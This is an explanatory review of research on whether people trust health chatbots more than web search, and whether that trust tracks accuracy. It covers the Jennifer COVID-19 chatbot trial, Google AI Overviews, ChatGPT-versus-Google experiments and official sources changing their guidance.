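# Trust and accuracy in health information from chatbots and search engines

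## What is being compared, and what would it mean for trust to track accuracy?

People have looked up health questions online since the early years of the web, mostly by typing a few words into a search engine and reading one or two of the results. Many now ask chatbots, which answer in conversation by text or voice. A tracking poll cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for health information or advice in the past year. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

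A chatbot answers in full sentences addressed to the person who asked. Readers may find such an answer easier to believe than a page of links, and this may be justified if the answer is also more often correct. Researchers have studied whether people trust chatbots more and whether that trust is deserved. Their results depend heavily on which chatbot and search page they tested, and on what they counted as trust.

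### How each kind of system produces an answer

A traditional web search engine keeps an index of web pages. For each query, it ranks the pages that match and returns a list of links, usually with each page's title, site name and a line or two of text. The search company wrote none of this material. Zhou and colleagues point out that the list can mix forum and social media posts with professionally written and institutionally vetted pages. Users get many clues for sorting them, such as a hospital's name, a date, an author or disagreement between results.

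Search engine users open a page and draw their own conclusion from it. A researcher measuring a search engine's accuracy can therefore score the top result, the page a participant opened, or the conclusion the participant reached, and one may be correct when another is wrong. Answer accuracy (how often the system's own output is correct) is thus a different measure from user accuracy (how often people reach the correct conclusion after using the system).

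Scripted chatbots answer from a set of stored replies. The program matches the user's question to the nearest entry, using a menu, keywords or some statistical language matching, and shows the corresponding reply. In an expert-curated chatbot, such as Jennifer, which answered questions about COVID-19, health professionals wrote or vetted the replies. A scripted chatbot cannot make up a new claim, but it can pick the wrong entry, have no entry for the question, or give outdated guidance. The main clue to the source of a reply is the name of the organisation behind the chatbot, sometimes with a link to an official page.

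Voice assistants, such as the older versions of Siri and Alexa, turn speech into text, identify the type of request and read one answer aloud, often a passage from a web page or a database entry. The listener may hear the site's name once. Because the assistant reads only one result, the listener can't tell whether other sources disagree.

The chatbots that became popular with ChatGPT in late 2022 run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates answers one word fragment at a time. This process doesn't tie each sentence to a specific source page. Early versions showed no sources by default, and the references they gave when asked might not exist. Readers had only the answer's fluency, detail and confident tone, along with the chatbot's brand, to go on.

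Generative search combines the search index with a language model. According to Google's guidance for website owners, its method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The ordinary ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the index, and the model then reviews them and writes a response with clickable links to supporting pages. The model also issues several related searches at once. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google has two products of this kind. AI Overviews are summaries above the links on a results page, and AI Mode is a separate, conversational interface. According to the help page for AI Mode, Google shows a set of links instead in some cases where it has too little confidence in the quality of a written answer.

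Generative search shows readers its sources again, but the cited pages don't always support the claims beside them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims. They used a language model, which they checked against human judges, to compare each claim with the pages cited. About 11% of the claims lacked support, including 4.1% where the cited pages contradicted the claim or one another and 7.0% where they did not address it. These figures measure citation support and not medical accuracy, since an unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who takes a link as proof will sometimes be wrong. Readers of health summaries also have more links to check, with a median of 11 cited pages per summary, compared with 8 across all topics.

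### Search engines and chatbots in late 2026

An older Google explainer's description of AI Overviews as "a different experience than interacting with an LLM-based chatbot" now fits poorly, though it was fair when they were short summaries with no reply box. In May 2026 Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that users worldwide could ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, keeping the context of the original search. By then, a year after its debut, AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reports that by the end of August some summaries on desktop computers opened fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box already in view.

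Google's home page changed in November. *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) describes a redesign that phases out the old button and adds a sidebar of the user's recent AI conversations, though pressing Enter still leads to the regular results page. A few days later, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the AI Mode button now switches the page between the two interfaces. The design is not settled, since *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported earlier that month that Google was also testing a results page without the AI Mode tab or the follow-up box. *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) covers changes to the links inside the answers from May.

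AI Overviews are a core feature that users cannot turn off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Someone who wants only links has to select the "Web" filter after each search to hide them.

How often a health search produces a written answer depends on how the person phrases it. Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview on 26.6% of 278 trending health queries. Across all topics, the rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. People who write to a search engine as they would to a chatbot are therefore far more likely to get a chatbot-like answer. The health figure deserves some caution because the sample is small and trending queries may not resemble what people type about their own symptoms.

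ChatGPT, in turn, has become more like a search engine. OpenAI added web search in 2024, with a button under the reply that opens a list of references (*Introducing ChatGPT search*). According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the program may now search without being asked when a question would benefit from current information. It can also search during voice conversations, and people can make it the default search engine in Chrome. The same help page warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Since July 2026, according to OpenAI, US users have also been able to let ChatGPT use their medical records and Apple Health data, so an answer may now be based partly on the user's own records.

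A 2023 experiment on Google and ChatGPT compared a list of links with prose that had no sources. Repeating it with Google and ChatGPT in December 2026 would often mean comparing two systems that both retrieve pages and write paragraphs. The words "chatbot" and "search engine" therefore don't identify what a study tested unless they come with a date and a description of what participants saw on screen.

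### Trust, credibility, satisfaction and reliance

A person can find a particular answer believable without trusting the tool that gave it, or trust the tool but doubt the answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) use "credibility" for how accurate, truthful and reliable the information seems. They use "trust" for how people regard the source, which develops over repeated use. Many other researchers use "trust" for both, so "trust in the information" (or "credibility") and "trust in the tool" are clearer terms.

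Trust in a piece of information and trust in a tool are both attitudes, and researchers measure them by asking people. Byeon and colleagues had participants rate a piece of information from 1 to 7 for believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness, and combined the five ratings into a credibility score. Questions about the tool are broader. Zhou and colleagues asked 500 people how much they trusted LLMs for health information in general, and then whether they would trust an LLM or traditional search more for each of five kinds of task, from medical questions to emotional companionship. Asking about separate tasks is useful because few people trust a tool equally for everything.

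Satisfaction is how pleased people are with the experience. Researchers measure it with ratings of ease or helpfulness, or by asking which system participants would rather use again. A fast, friendly system can score well while giving poor advice, and users who never learn the advice was poor have no reason to rate the system lower.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. Researchers usually measure it by having people make a decision, showing them advice and recording whether they follow it. Following wrong advice is overreliance. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues review, the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

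A chatbot design that satisfies users more can also make them worse at judging when to rely on it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, four versions of a chatbot with identical health content. The workers most liked the version that spoke through stories of other health workers, and they often trusted it when it was wrong. They least liked the version that spoke in the formal voice of the health department, but its tone made them stop and cross-check. Choosing a design from a survey of preferences alone would therefore have favored the riskier one. The study is small and its participants had some health training, so the pattern may not hold for the general public.

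Clicks on sources are another behavioural measure, but they are hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults and found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. An absent click might mean that the reader trusted the summary, but it might as easily mean that the question was trivial or that the reader gave up. The gap between 8% and 15% may also partly reflect differences between the searches, because Pew did not assign summaries at random and the searches that trigger them tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions.

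Reliance is also hard to score in health because, as Zhou and colleagues note, somebody has to know the right answer to call reliance appropriate, and the people asking usually cannot check it themselves. Experimenters therefore choose questions with settled answers, but their tests then provide less evidence about questions without settled answers, where a person may most want help.

### Two senses of tracking, and the trust gap

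Trust can track accuracy between tools, meaning that people place more trust in the more accurate tool. This matters to someone choosing where to take a question. Trust can also track accuracy between answers, meaning that people trust a single tool's accurate answers more than its inaccurate ones. This protects someone who already has an answer and must decide whether to act on it.

The trust gap measures how well trust tracks accuracy from one answer to another. It is trust in accurate answers minus trust in inaccurate ones. Where a study records behaviour, it is the acceptance rate for accurate answers minus the rate for inaccurate ones. If people accept 70% of the right answers they see and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the truth of an answer makes no difference to whether people accept it. Wadhwa and colleagues call much the same idea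 "calibrated trust", which they describe as following correct advice while resisting incorrect advice.

A format can raise trust in all answers without widening the gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones. Suppose a warmer tone lifts acceptance of right answers from 70% to 85% and of wrong answers from 30% to 45%. Average trust rises by 15 points, but the gap is still 40 points, so people accept more answers without getting better at telling good ones from bad. Explanations, a popular remedy, have shown a similar pattern. Several studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that adding explanations to an AI system's recommendations increased reliance without helping people distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

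An invented example shows how the two senses can come apart. Search users accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Chatbot users accept 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so their gap is only 20 points. Whether they end up worse off depends on how often each system is right. If *a* is the share of answers that are accurate, *r* the share of right answers that users accept and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then wrong answers make up this fraction of everything accepted:

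(1 − *a*)*w* / [*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*]

The table shows this per 100 answers for two cases. In the first, the chatbot is more accurate than search. In the second, both are 50% accurate, as might happen early in an outbreak, when reliable information is scarce and official advice keeps changing.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
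| Search, 60% accurate | 42 | 12 | 22% |
| Chatbot, 80% accurate | 68 | 13 | 16% |
| Search, 50% accurate | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| Chatbot, 50% accurate | 42.5 | 32.5 | 43% |

In the top two rows, trust tracks accuracy between tools, because people accept more of the chatbot's answers (81 in 100, against 54 for search) and the chatbot is more often right. Among answers from the same tool, trust separates right from wrong less well for the chatbot than for search. A smaller share of the answers that chatbot users accept is wrong, because the chatbot makes so few mistakes, but they accept slightly more wrong answers in total than search users do.

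When both systems are 50% accurate, chatbot users lose that protection. They judge answers exactly as before, with the same 20-point gap, but more than two in five of the answers they accept are now wrong. By the same formula, this chatbot would have to be about 73% accurate to leave its users with the same share of wrong answers as users of a search engine that is 60% accurate.

The measured gap depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as on how the system presents them. Most people will reject an answer that recommends drinking bleach, but nearly everyone may miss a dose that is wrong by a factor of two. A system that no longer makes crude errors could therefore show a smaller gap than a worse system, even if people read both equally carefully. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the errors, an experimenter has to put the same right and wrong answers into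 both formats.

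## Did a chatbot earn more trust than web search during COVID-19?

During an outbreak, people want answers before scientists agree on them. In the first months of COVID-19, researchers disagreed about whether the virus spread through the air, and case counts and mask rules kept changing, so correct advice could be out of date within two months. The accuracy of a chatbot or web page therefore depended on how quickly somebody updated it, which matters much less for questions about heartburn or a sprained ankle.

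People are also more anxious when they search. In *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information Access*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain why this makes mistakes more likely. People look for information partly to calm themselves, but the amount of it tires them and leaves them less able to spot false claims. Those who can't find a credible answer in time tend to turn to informal channels, where they encounter more rumours. With a new disease, people may not know which words to search for.

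In the early weeks of the outbreak, the information people found online depended partly on which search engine they used. On 26 February 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, researchers searched for "coronavirus" in three languages on six search engines. According to the Social Science Research Council's *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, the engines prioritized different kinds of sources, such as government websites or alternative media.

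Searching can also make a false story more believable. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* describes experiments in which members of the public and six professional fact-checkers judged whether the same news articles were true. Members of the public were about 20% more likely to rate false or misleading information as true when the researchers encouraged them to search online first. The pattern held for news about COVID-19. In one of the experiments, more than a third of the people who looked up a false or misleading article came across misinformation. Participants had already read the article they were searching about, so the finding applies more to checking a rumour than to asking an open question, though checking rumours is a large part of what people do in an outbreak.

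### How volunteers built Jennifer

A group of scientists and engineers thought a chatbot with vetted answers could do better than the open web. Their chatbot, Jennifer, launched on a website and Facebook Messenger on 8 March 2020. It ran on software from Juji, a chatbot company.

Jennifer used a machine-learning model to match each question to a stored answer. If the match was too weak, the chatbot asked a follow-up question or offered a list of similar questions it could answer. It also opened with a menu of topics, since few people at that stage knew what to ask.

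The organisers recruited volunteers through open calls on social media and in scientific networks. Over six months, 159 scientists and professionals from 141 institutions joined. Xiao and colleagues describe four roles:

- Curators researched each new question and wrote the answer. The organisers gave this role only to a small number of people with verified expertise, such as health professionals and virologists.
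- Helpers checked the answer, made it easier to read, and wrote other ways of asking the same question so that the matching model would recognise them.
- Testers put the question to a private copy of the chatbot in several wordings to see whether the right answer came up.
- Admins assigned the work and made the final checks. The admin who checked an answer's science could not also be the one who checked its language.

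Every answer needed evidence from a reliable source, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the WHO, and approval from at least one medical expert. Writers had to be open about uncertainty. They also had to acknowledge the stress a user might be feeling, which the team hoped would help build trust. When asked whether children were at risk, for instance, Jennifer replied that nobody seemed to be immune, that children so far made up fewer cases than adults, and that the reason was unknown. It also pointed to the CDC and to a study of infected children in China. A program filled in answer templates from official data for numbers that changed daily, such as local case counts.

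By the end of August 2020, the volunteers had produced more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. Jennifer had answered 76% of the 2,982 questions that users asked in 1,252 chats. Some people came back with the same question in case the answer had changed, and others wanted to verify something they had heard. A few told the chatbot that they were scared or had lost a job.

Keeping the answers current was the hardest part. Xiao and colleagues interviewed nine volunteers, and one said it was "impossible" to keep up with everything. The team could automate the statistics, but somebody had to read government websites for policy changes, and there was no central list of new findings about the disease. Testing also became harder, because each new entry could interfere with the retrieval of older ones. One admin spent about 20 hours a week on the project through March, April and much of May, but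 most volunteers were active only in the first three months. A curated chatbot's accuracy in an outbreak thus depends on experts continuing to maintain it, and their enthusiasm may fade well before the outbreak ends.

### Seventy-seven people with two tools

Xiao and colleagues tested Jennifer against web search in early 2021. They recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 77 who finished and passed the checks for attention and duplicate entries. Each person did one round of questions with Jennifer and another with a search engine of their choice, in random order. All but two chose Google, which did not yet show AI summaries above its results.

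In each round, participants had ten minutes to answer five multiple-choice questions about COVID-19, with a bonus for getting all five right. The researchers wanted questions that few people could answer from memory, so they collected 80 from published quizzes, tested them on 54 other people who had no help, and kept 18 of the hardest. Those 54 people got only 20% of the 18 right. The questions covered how the virus spread, where it came from and what public authorities were doing, all common subjects of misinformation. To keep the test fair, the researchers chose the questions without checking which ones Jennifer could answer.

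After each round participants rated their experience on five-point scales.

| Measure | Jennifer | Search engine | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accuracy (share of questions right) | 0.69 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with time and effort (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.18 | No |
| Comprehensibility (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.18 | No |

The accuracy difference is a little under one extra correct answer in five. The standardised effect (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) is 0.53, which is medium-sized. The effect on trust is smaller, at 0.33, and less certain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.44 points, so Jennifer's real advantage in trust could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly double the estimate.

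The trust scale had seven items. Xiao and colleagues interpret a higher score as more willingness to trust the information and to use the tool again, so the score mixes trust in the information with trust in the tool.

The ratings for time and effort favored Jennifer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), so it doesn't establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that Jennifer led to higher user satisfaction. It also doesn't establish that people found the two tools equally satisfying, because a study of 77 people could easily have missed an advantage for Jennifer as large as the one in trust.

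Jennifer and web search scored almost the same on comprehensibility, which is more surprising because the team had put so much work into plain language. Some participants complained that Jennifer's answers were long and arrived in a quick burst of messages. Part of the length came from the caveats and evidence the team had insisted on. Others said the chatbot misunderstood their questions. With web search, some participants had trouble finding the right search terms or found the page of results overwhelming.

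### Curated answers or conversation?

These results do not show that conversation works better than links. Jennifer's users got vetted answers, with a source attached, in a chat with a character who had a human name and a kind manner, while search users got a ranked list drawn from the whole web. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy or trust, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The researchers could have separated them by giving a third group the same 10,000 answers on an ordinary website with a search box.

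The curated content most likely explains the difference in accuracy. Jennifer's volunteers had already found official pages and checked that they were reliable. The search engines indexed many of the same pages, but people had to find and assess them on their own. One participant described working out which sites belonged to a government or a medical authority, and skimming a journal article to learn whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, might treat COVID-19. The choice of questions probably also widened the difference, since the open web is least reliable on subjects that attract false claims.

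The reason for the extra trust is less clear. Several participants said they trusted Jennifer because it named its sources, and another because it "acted like a best friend" and replied like a human. Xiao and colleagues suggest that both the sources and the human-like design contributed. But they acknowledge that they did not ask participants how human Jennifer seemed, so they could not check whether people who found it more human trusted it more. Experiments that change one human-like feature at a time could test this better.

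Participants learned the correct answers only at the end, so knowing that Jennifer had given them a better score can't explain why they trusted it more. They may still have had good reasons to, because someone who has just read a direct answer with a CDC link beside it has more grounds for confidence than someone who has guessed after skimming three websites.

The researchers took their answer key from credible sources such as the CDC and the WHO, and Jennifer's volunteers relied on the same two organisations. "Accurate" in this trial therefore largely means "in agreement with official advice at the time". This standard is sensible for most questions, and any alternative would have been harder to defend. But if an agency was slow to change its position, Jennifer and the answer key would probably both have been wrong, and a search user who found newer research would have lost a point.

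The trial left out vaccines because the facts about them were changing too quickly. This made the scoring more reliable, but it removed the topic on which Jennifer's stored answers were most likely to be out of date. Early 2021 was also a fairly favorable time to test both tools, because Jennifer's question bank had grown for months and search engines had begun to highlight credible sources on COVID-19. Nobody knows how the two would have compared in March 2020, when Jennifer had few answers and there was little reliable information online.

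The participants were not typical of the public. Their median age was between 25 and 34, about 60% used a chatbot at least once a week, and they had rated chatbots 3.83 out of 5 for trustworthiness before the trial. The analysis adjusts for these attitudes, but people who dislike chatbots might have reacted differently. One of the paper's authors also works for Juji, and the trial tested the team's own chatbot.

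With those reservations, participants trusted Jennifer more than web search and also answered more accurately with it. Whether trust tracked accuracy from one answer to the next is unknown, because participants gave a single trust rating for each round of five questions. They still got 31% of the questions wrong with Jennifer, and may have been just as confident about those answers. Xiao and colleagues warn that trust in a chatbot may leave people less able to notice when one of its answers is wrong, and that malicious actors could exploit this.

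### Chatbots about COVID-19 vaccines

Sacha Altay and colleagues, a team of cognitive scientists, built a French chatbot to answer 51 common questions about COVID-19 vaccines, the subject that Jennifer's trial avoided. As with Jennifer, people wrote the answers in advance. According to *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, from the French national research centre (CNRS), the team chose the questions from surveys on why people hesitated and prepared the answers from scientific sources, and vaccine specialists approved them.

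Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* describes a study in which 338 people used the chatbot and 305 others read a brief paragraph about the vaccines. After a few minutes with the chatbot, the number of participants with a positive view of vaccination rose by 37%, and the number who said they would refuse a vaccine fell by 20%. Attitudes in the other group barely changed.

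These are large changes for a few minutes of reading, but they don't show whether people trusted the chatbot more than web search, because nobody in the experiment used a search engine. The comparison group also got far less information, so the chatbot may have worked simply because it had an answer to each person's particular worry. A well-organised page with the same 51 questions might have done as much. And the experimenters measured attitudes to vaccines, which can improve without any change in how much people trust chatbots.

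The follow-up gives better evidence about reliance. CNRS reports that half of the chatbot group later tried to persuade others to get vaccinated, and that three-quarters of those people said they had used information from the chatbot. People seldom repeat an argument to friends and relatives unless they find it believable. In an outbreak, this sharing also means that a chatbot's answers, right or wrong, can reach people who have never used it. However, the evidence is self-reported, and the participants were younger and more educated than the general population. When CNRS described the work, it was unclear whether the effects would last or extend to the people most opposed to vaccination.

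Results for other vaccine chatbots are less consistent. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots* reports mixed findings that varied by target population. In Japan, researchers surveyed users of Corowa-kun, a free chatbot in a messaging app, about its effect on their vaccine hesitancy. This survey of existing users can't show what they would have thought after a web search.

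### How people judged COVID-19 search results

The Jennifer trial treated web search as a single source, but a search page lists claims from many sources, and people may trust some of them and not others. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments on this question, conducted at Cornell University with 3,196 US participants.

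The researchers made pages that looked like ordinary Google results, with a question about COVID-19 at the top and ten links below. One group saw ten accurate results, mostly from established medical websites that agreed with the scientific consensus. For other groups, the researchers replaced one of the top three results with misinformation. In the first experiment, which ran in January 2022, the questions were about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines for children, including fears about fertility and cancer, and the false results came from social media sites. Participants clicked the result they would choose to answer the question. They then saw the page again with one result highlighted and rated how trustworthy that result was.

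People clicked higher-ranked results more often, as in many earlier studies, but did not trust them more. They may click the top link just because it is the quickest way to start.

Participants trusted the misinformation much less than the accurate results, even when it appeared at the top of the page. The Jennifer trial did not measure this difference in trust. A false result near the top also did not make people doubt the accurate ones below it.

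The clicks are weaker evidence of good judgement than the ratings. At least nine of the ten results on every page were accurate, so a person clicking at random would have picked an accurate one at least 90% of the time. The false results may have been fairly easy to spot, since the researchers had tested them in advance to confirm that people with the relevant facts would judge them false. A social media post may also have stood out among medical websites. Someone who searches for a rumour in its own words may get a much worse page. This difference in page quality probably explains much of the contrast with the tests in Scientific American, where searching made false news more believable. People in those tests ran their own searches, and many came across misinformation. People seem to judge search results reasonably well when most of the page is accurate, but a search engine can't guarantee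 such a page during an outbreak.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested warning banners similar to those Google was using for unreliable results. One banner, a general warning that the sources might be unreliable, made people trust accurate results less. The researchers could not establish whether it also reduced trust in false results. If it did not, the banner would have narrowed the gap in trust between accurate and false results.

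These experiments had no chatbot condition, but their participants could compare other results, whereas Jennifer's users got one answer, usually with a link, and had to rely on the volunteers to get it right. That reliance was mostly reasonable, because experts had checked the answers before users saw them.

### When the official source changes

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes it as an AI chatbot that bases its answers on official government sources and was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Jennifer's experts checked each stored answer before release, whereas America.gov restricts which sources its answers may come from. Its accuracy on health therefore depends on what government agencies have published and how well the model uses it.

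The day after the chatbot's launch, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and CBS News correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite the CDC and other agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The government was thus encouraging people to trust AI for health advice while running a chatbot and controlling the sources it cited.

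The CDC was one of the main sources for Jennifer's volunteers in 2020, and the researchers used it to mark participants' answers. But an official source can become less reliable. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025) reported in November that the agency had rewritten its page on vaccines and autism to promote the claim that vaccines may cause autism, although decades of studies have found no such link. Sources at the agency told CBS News that political appointees at the health department devised the change. Previously, the agency had changed such pages only after consulting its own subject experts.

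Jennifer was convincing partly because it linked to the CDC, which was a good reason to trust it. But a reader who trusted the rewritten page for the same reason would have been misled. A chatbot that treated every official page as correct would have repeated that page's errors, and its users would have seen no conflicting result beside the answer to make them doubt it. Web search gives some protection here, since a page of links may show the CDC's statement next to one from a medical society that disagrees. Jennifer's process also gave some protection, because a medical expert had to approve each answer and any volunteer could flag one that looked out of date.

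The people who run a chatbot can also change its behaviour quickly. The US government's America.gov chatbot at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including his claim that he won the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it then stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, though it still contradicted some of his other claims. The same could happen with health questions, so the trust people build up over months of good answers may be out of date after a single revision.

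General-purpose chatbots are now asked the same kinds of question in newer outbreaks. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, October 2026) described how a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania questioned ChatGPT about the measles vaccine to see whether it would give evidence-based answers or support vaccine scepticism. The centre's staff, like Gounder, asked the questions themselves. Such tests can show what a chatbot tells people, and researchers can repeat them within days of a new model or a change in official advice. To learn whether the public believes the answers more than a page of search results, researchers would need something closer to the Jennifer trial, with current chatbots and search pages.

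## Do people trust chatbots more than search engines for everyday health questions?

Jennifer answered questions about one disease, and experts had checked its replies. Most health questions are more ordinary, such as how to treat dry eyes or whether anxiety can cause breathlessness. People now ask general-purpose chatbots many of these questions, and no expert reviews the answers first. For such questions, people in a small laboratory study trusted ChatGPT more than Google, but in a larger survey soon afterwards, people who used both chatbots and search engines trusted them about equally.

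### Finding a cancer trial by conversation

*Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents* (Bickmore, Utami and colleagues, 2016), published well before ChatGPT, compared two ways of searching the US National Cancer Institute's database of more than 10,000 clinical trials. The 89 participants had an average age of 59, and nearly all had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 43 to a scripted chatbot and 46 to the institute's own search page, which had keyword boxes and menus.

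The chatbot was an animated character that spoke aloud, interviewed people about what they wanted and showed them matching trials. People answered by picking a reply from a list, so they didn't have to think of search terms. Both tools searched the same trials, which makes this a closer comparison of interfaces than the Jennifer trial. But the chatbot also shortened the trials' titles, explained difficult words and showed details in stages, so its users read slightly different text.

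Each participant looked for a suitable trial for themselves and then for Rosa, a fictional 70-year-old with breast cancer who wanted a treatment trial. The researchers had set Rosa's requirements, so they could check whether people found a trial that met them.

| Measure | Chatbot | Search page | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, searching for themselves (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 3.2 | <0.001 |
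| Satisfaction, searching for Rosa (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.2 | <0.001 |
| How well Rosa's trial seemed to match (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.4 | <0.01 |
| Found a correct trial for Rosa | 43% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.13 |

Chatbot users were much more satisfied, by almost one standard deviation, but their advantage in finding a correct trial could easily be due to chance. They were also less likely to feel that Rosa's task took too much time, although they spent about two minutes longer on it on average.

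*The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises a later study by Liang and colleagues that found a similar pattern. People who used Microsoft's Bing Chat and Bing Search for 24 tasks were more satisfied and felt more successful with the chatbot, but did no better with it than with the search engine. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped someone find the right answer.

The chatbot may have helped people with low health literacy, meaning those who have difficulty finding and acting on health information. Five of the 14 who used it found a correct trial for Rosa, compared with none of the eight who used the search page. This fits earlier research in which people with low health literacy struggled with keyword search. Bickmore and colleagues report a *P* value of 0.05, but their test is unreliable for such small counts, and an exact test gives about 0.12.

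The difference in trust was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference. The standardised difference was about 0.34, almost the same as in the Jennifer trial, and a study with fewer than 50 people in each group would miss a real difference of that size more often than not. By chance, the chatbot group also included more people with low health literacy (15 versus eight). Across both groups, these people were more likely to say that the trials they read met their criteria, so the imbalance may have raised the chatbot's ratings.

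### Google and GPT-4 in a university laboratory

The best-known direct comparison of trust in ChatGPT and Google for health questions, *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), is much smaller, with 21 participants recruited through a university. Fifteen were between 18 and 24, and nearly all had a university degree. All regularly used search engines, and 15 also used chatbots.

Each person answered three health questions with Google and three different ones with ChatGPT, and the researchers varied which tool came first. ChatGPT used the July 2023 version of GPT-4 and could not search the web. The questions came from a Yahoo forum, and each set of three included one about general facts, one about treatment and one about symptoms. People could search again or ask follow-up questions until they were satisfied with the answer.

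After each question, participants rated the information on 11 statements, such as whether it appeared objective. After finishing with a tool, they rated the tool on 15 statements and said whether they intended to use it for health questions.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.05 | 3.77 |
| Trust in the tool | 3.58 | 3.31 |
| Intention to use it for health information | 3.52 | 3.57 |

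Both differences in trust are statistically significant (*p* = 0.017 for the information and *p* = 0.02 for the tool) but imprecise. The reported statistics imply that ChatGPT's real advantage in either kind of trust could be anywhere from 0.05 to about 0.5 points. With so few participants, a difference had to be at least roughly 0.22 points to be significant. If the real difference is smaller, a study of this size would either fail to detect it or overestimate it.

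The rating of the tool needs extra caution because its 15 statements covered ease of use and satisfaction as well as reliability. Some of ChatGPT's lead may only mean that people enjoyed using it. People's answers to these statements were also less consistent with one another than their answers about the information, with an internal consistency of 0.62 compared with 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

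ChatGPT's lead was similar for all three kinds of question. Sun and colleagues suggest that trust may depend more on people's general view of a tool than on the task. But each participant tried only one question of each kind per tool, so the study could have detected only a large difference between the kinds. The questions also weren't the participants' own, and people may judge an answer about a stranger's dry eyes less strictly than one about a lump they have just found.

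In interviews afterwards, participants explained their ratings. One liked the structure of ChatGPT's answers, which explained a disease, listed the symptoms and added that there might be more. Another liked that they could describe a sore foot in a whole paragraph, which "Google would never understand". ChatGPT gave a direct answer with some background and kept the context of earlier questions, whereas Google users had to piece an answer together from several pages. Ten participants complained about commercial content on Google.

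Participants trusted an answer less if it contained "maybe" or "I'm not sure", but also if it sounded too certain, because, as one participant put it, the answer is "never so straightforward". Participants found technical vocabulary credible, though it made answers harder to understand. One said that a very human way of talking could seem unprofessional on some subjects.

The interviews also help explain why people who trusted ChatGPT more were no keener to use it. Participants missed having links to sources, and one had checked the references ChatGPT supplied and found them all wrong. Many combined several sources and particularly trusted official sites such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Some preferred to control the search, especially on unfamiliar subjects, because they could check things as they went. Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT works as a "stepping stone"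 to further searching and does not replace Google. People can find an answer believable and still want to look elsewhere before acting on it. One participant would follow advice to drink water and stay in bed, but not advice to take a pill.

These are participants' own explanations, and people often don't know what made them trust something. ChatGPT and Google differed in structure, tone, directness, advertising and content, so the ratings can't show which of these differences mattered.

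Sun and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were correct. The extra 0.28 points of trust in ChatGPT may have been deserved if GPT-4 answered these fairly simple questions better than the pages people found through Google, but would be worrying if it answered them worse.

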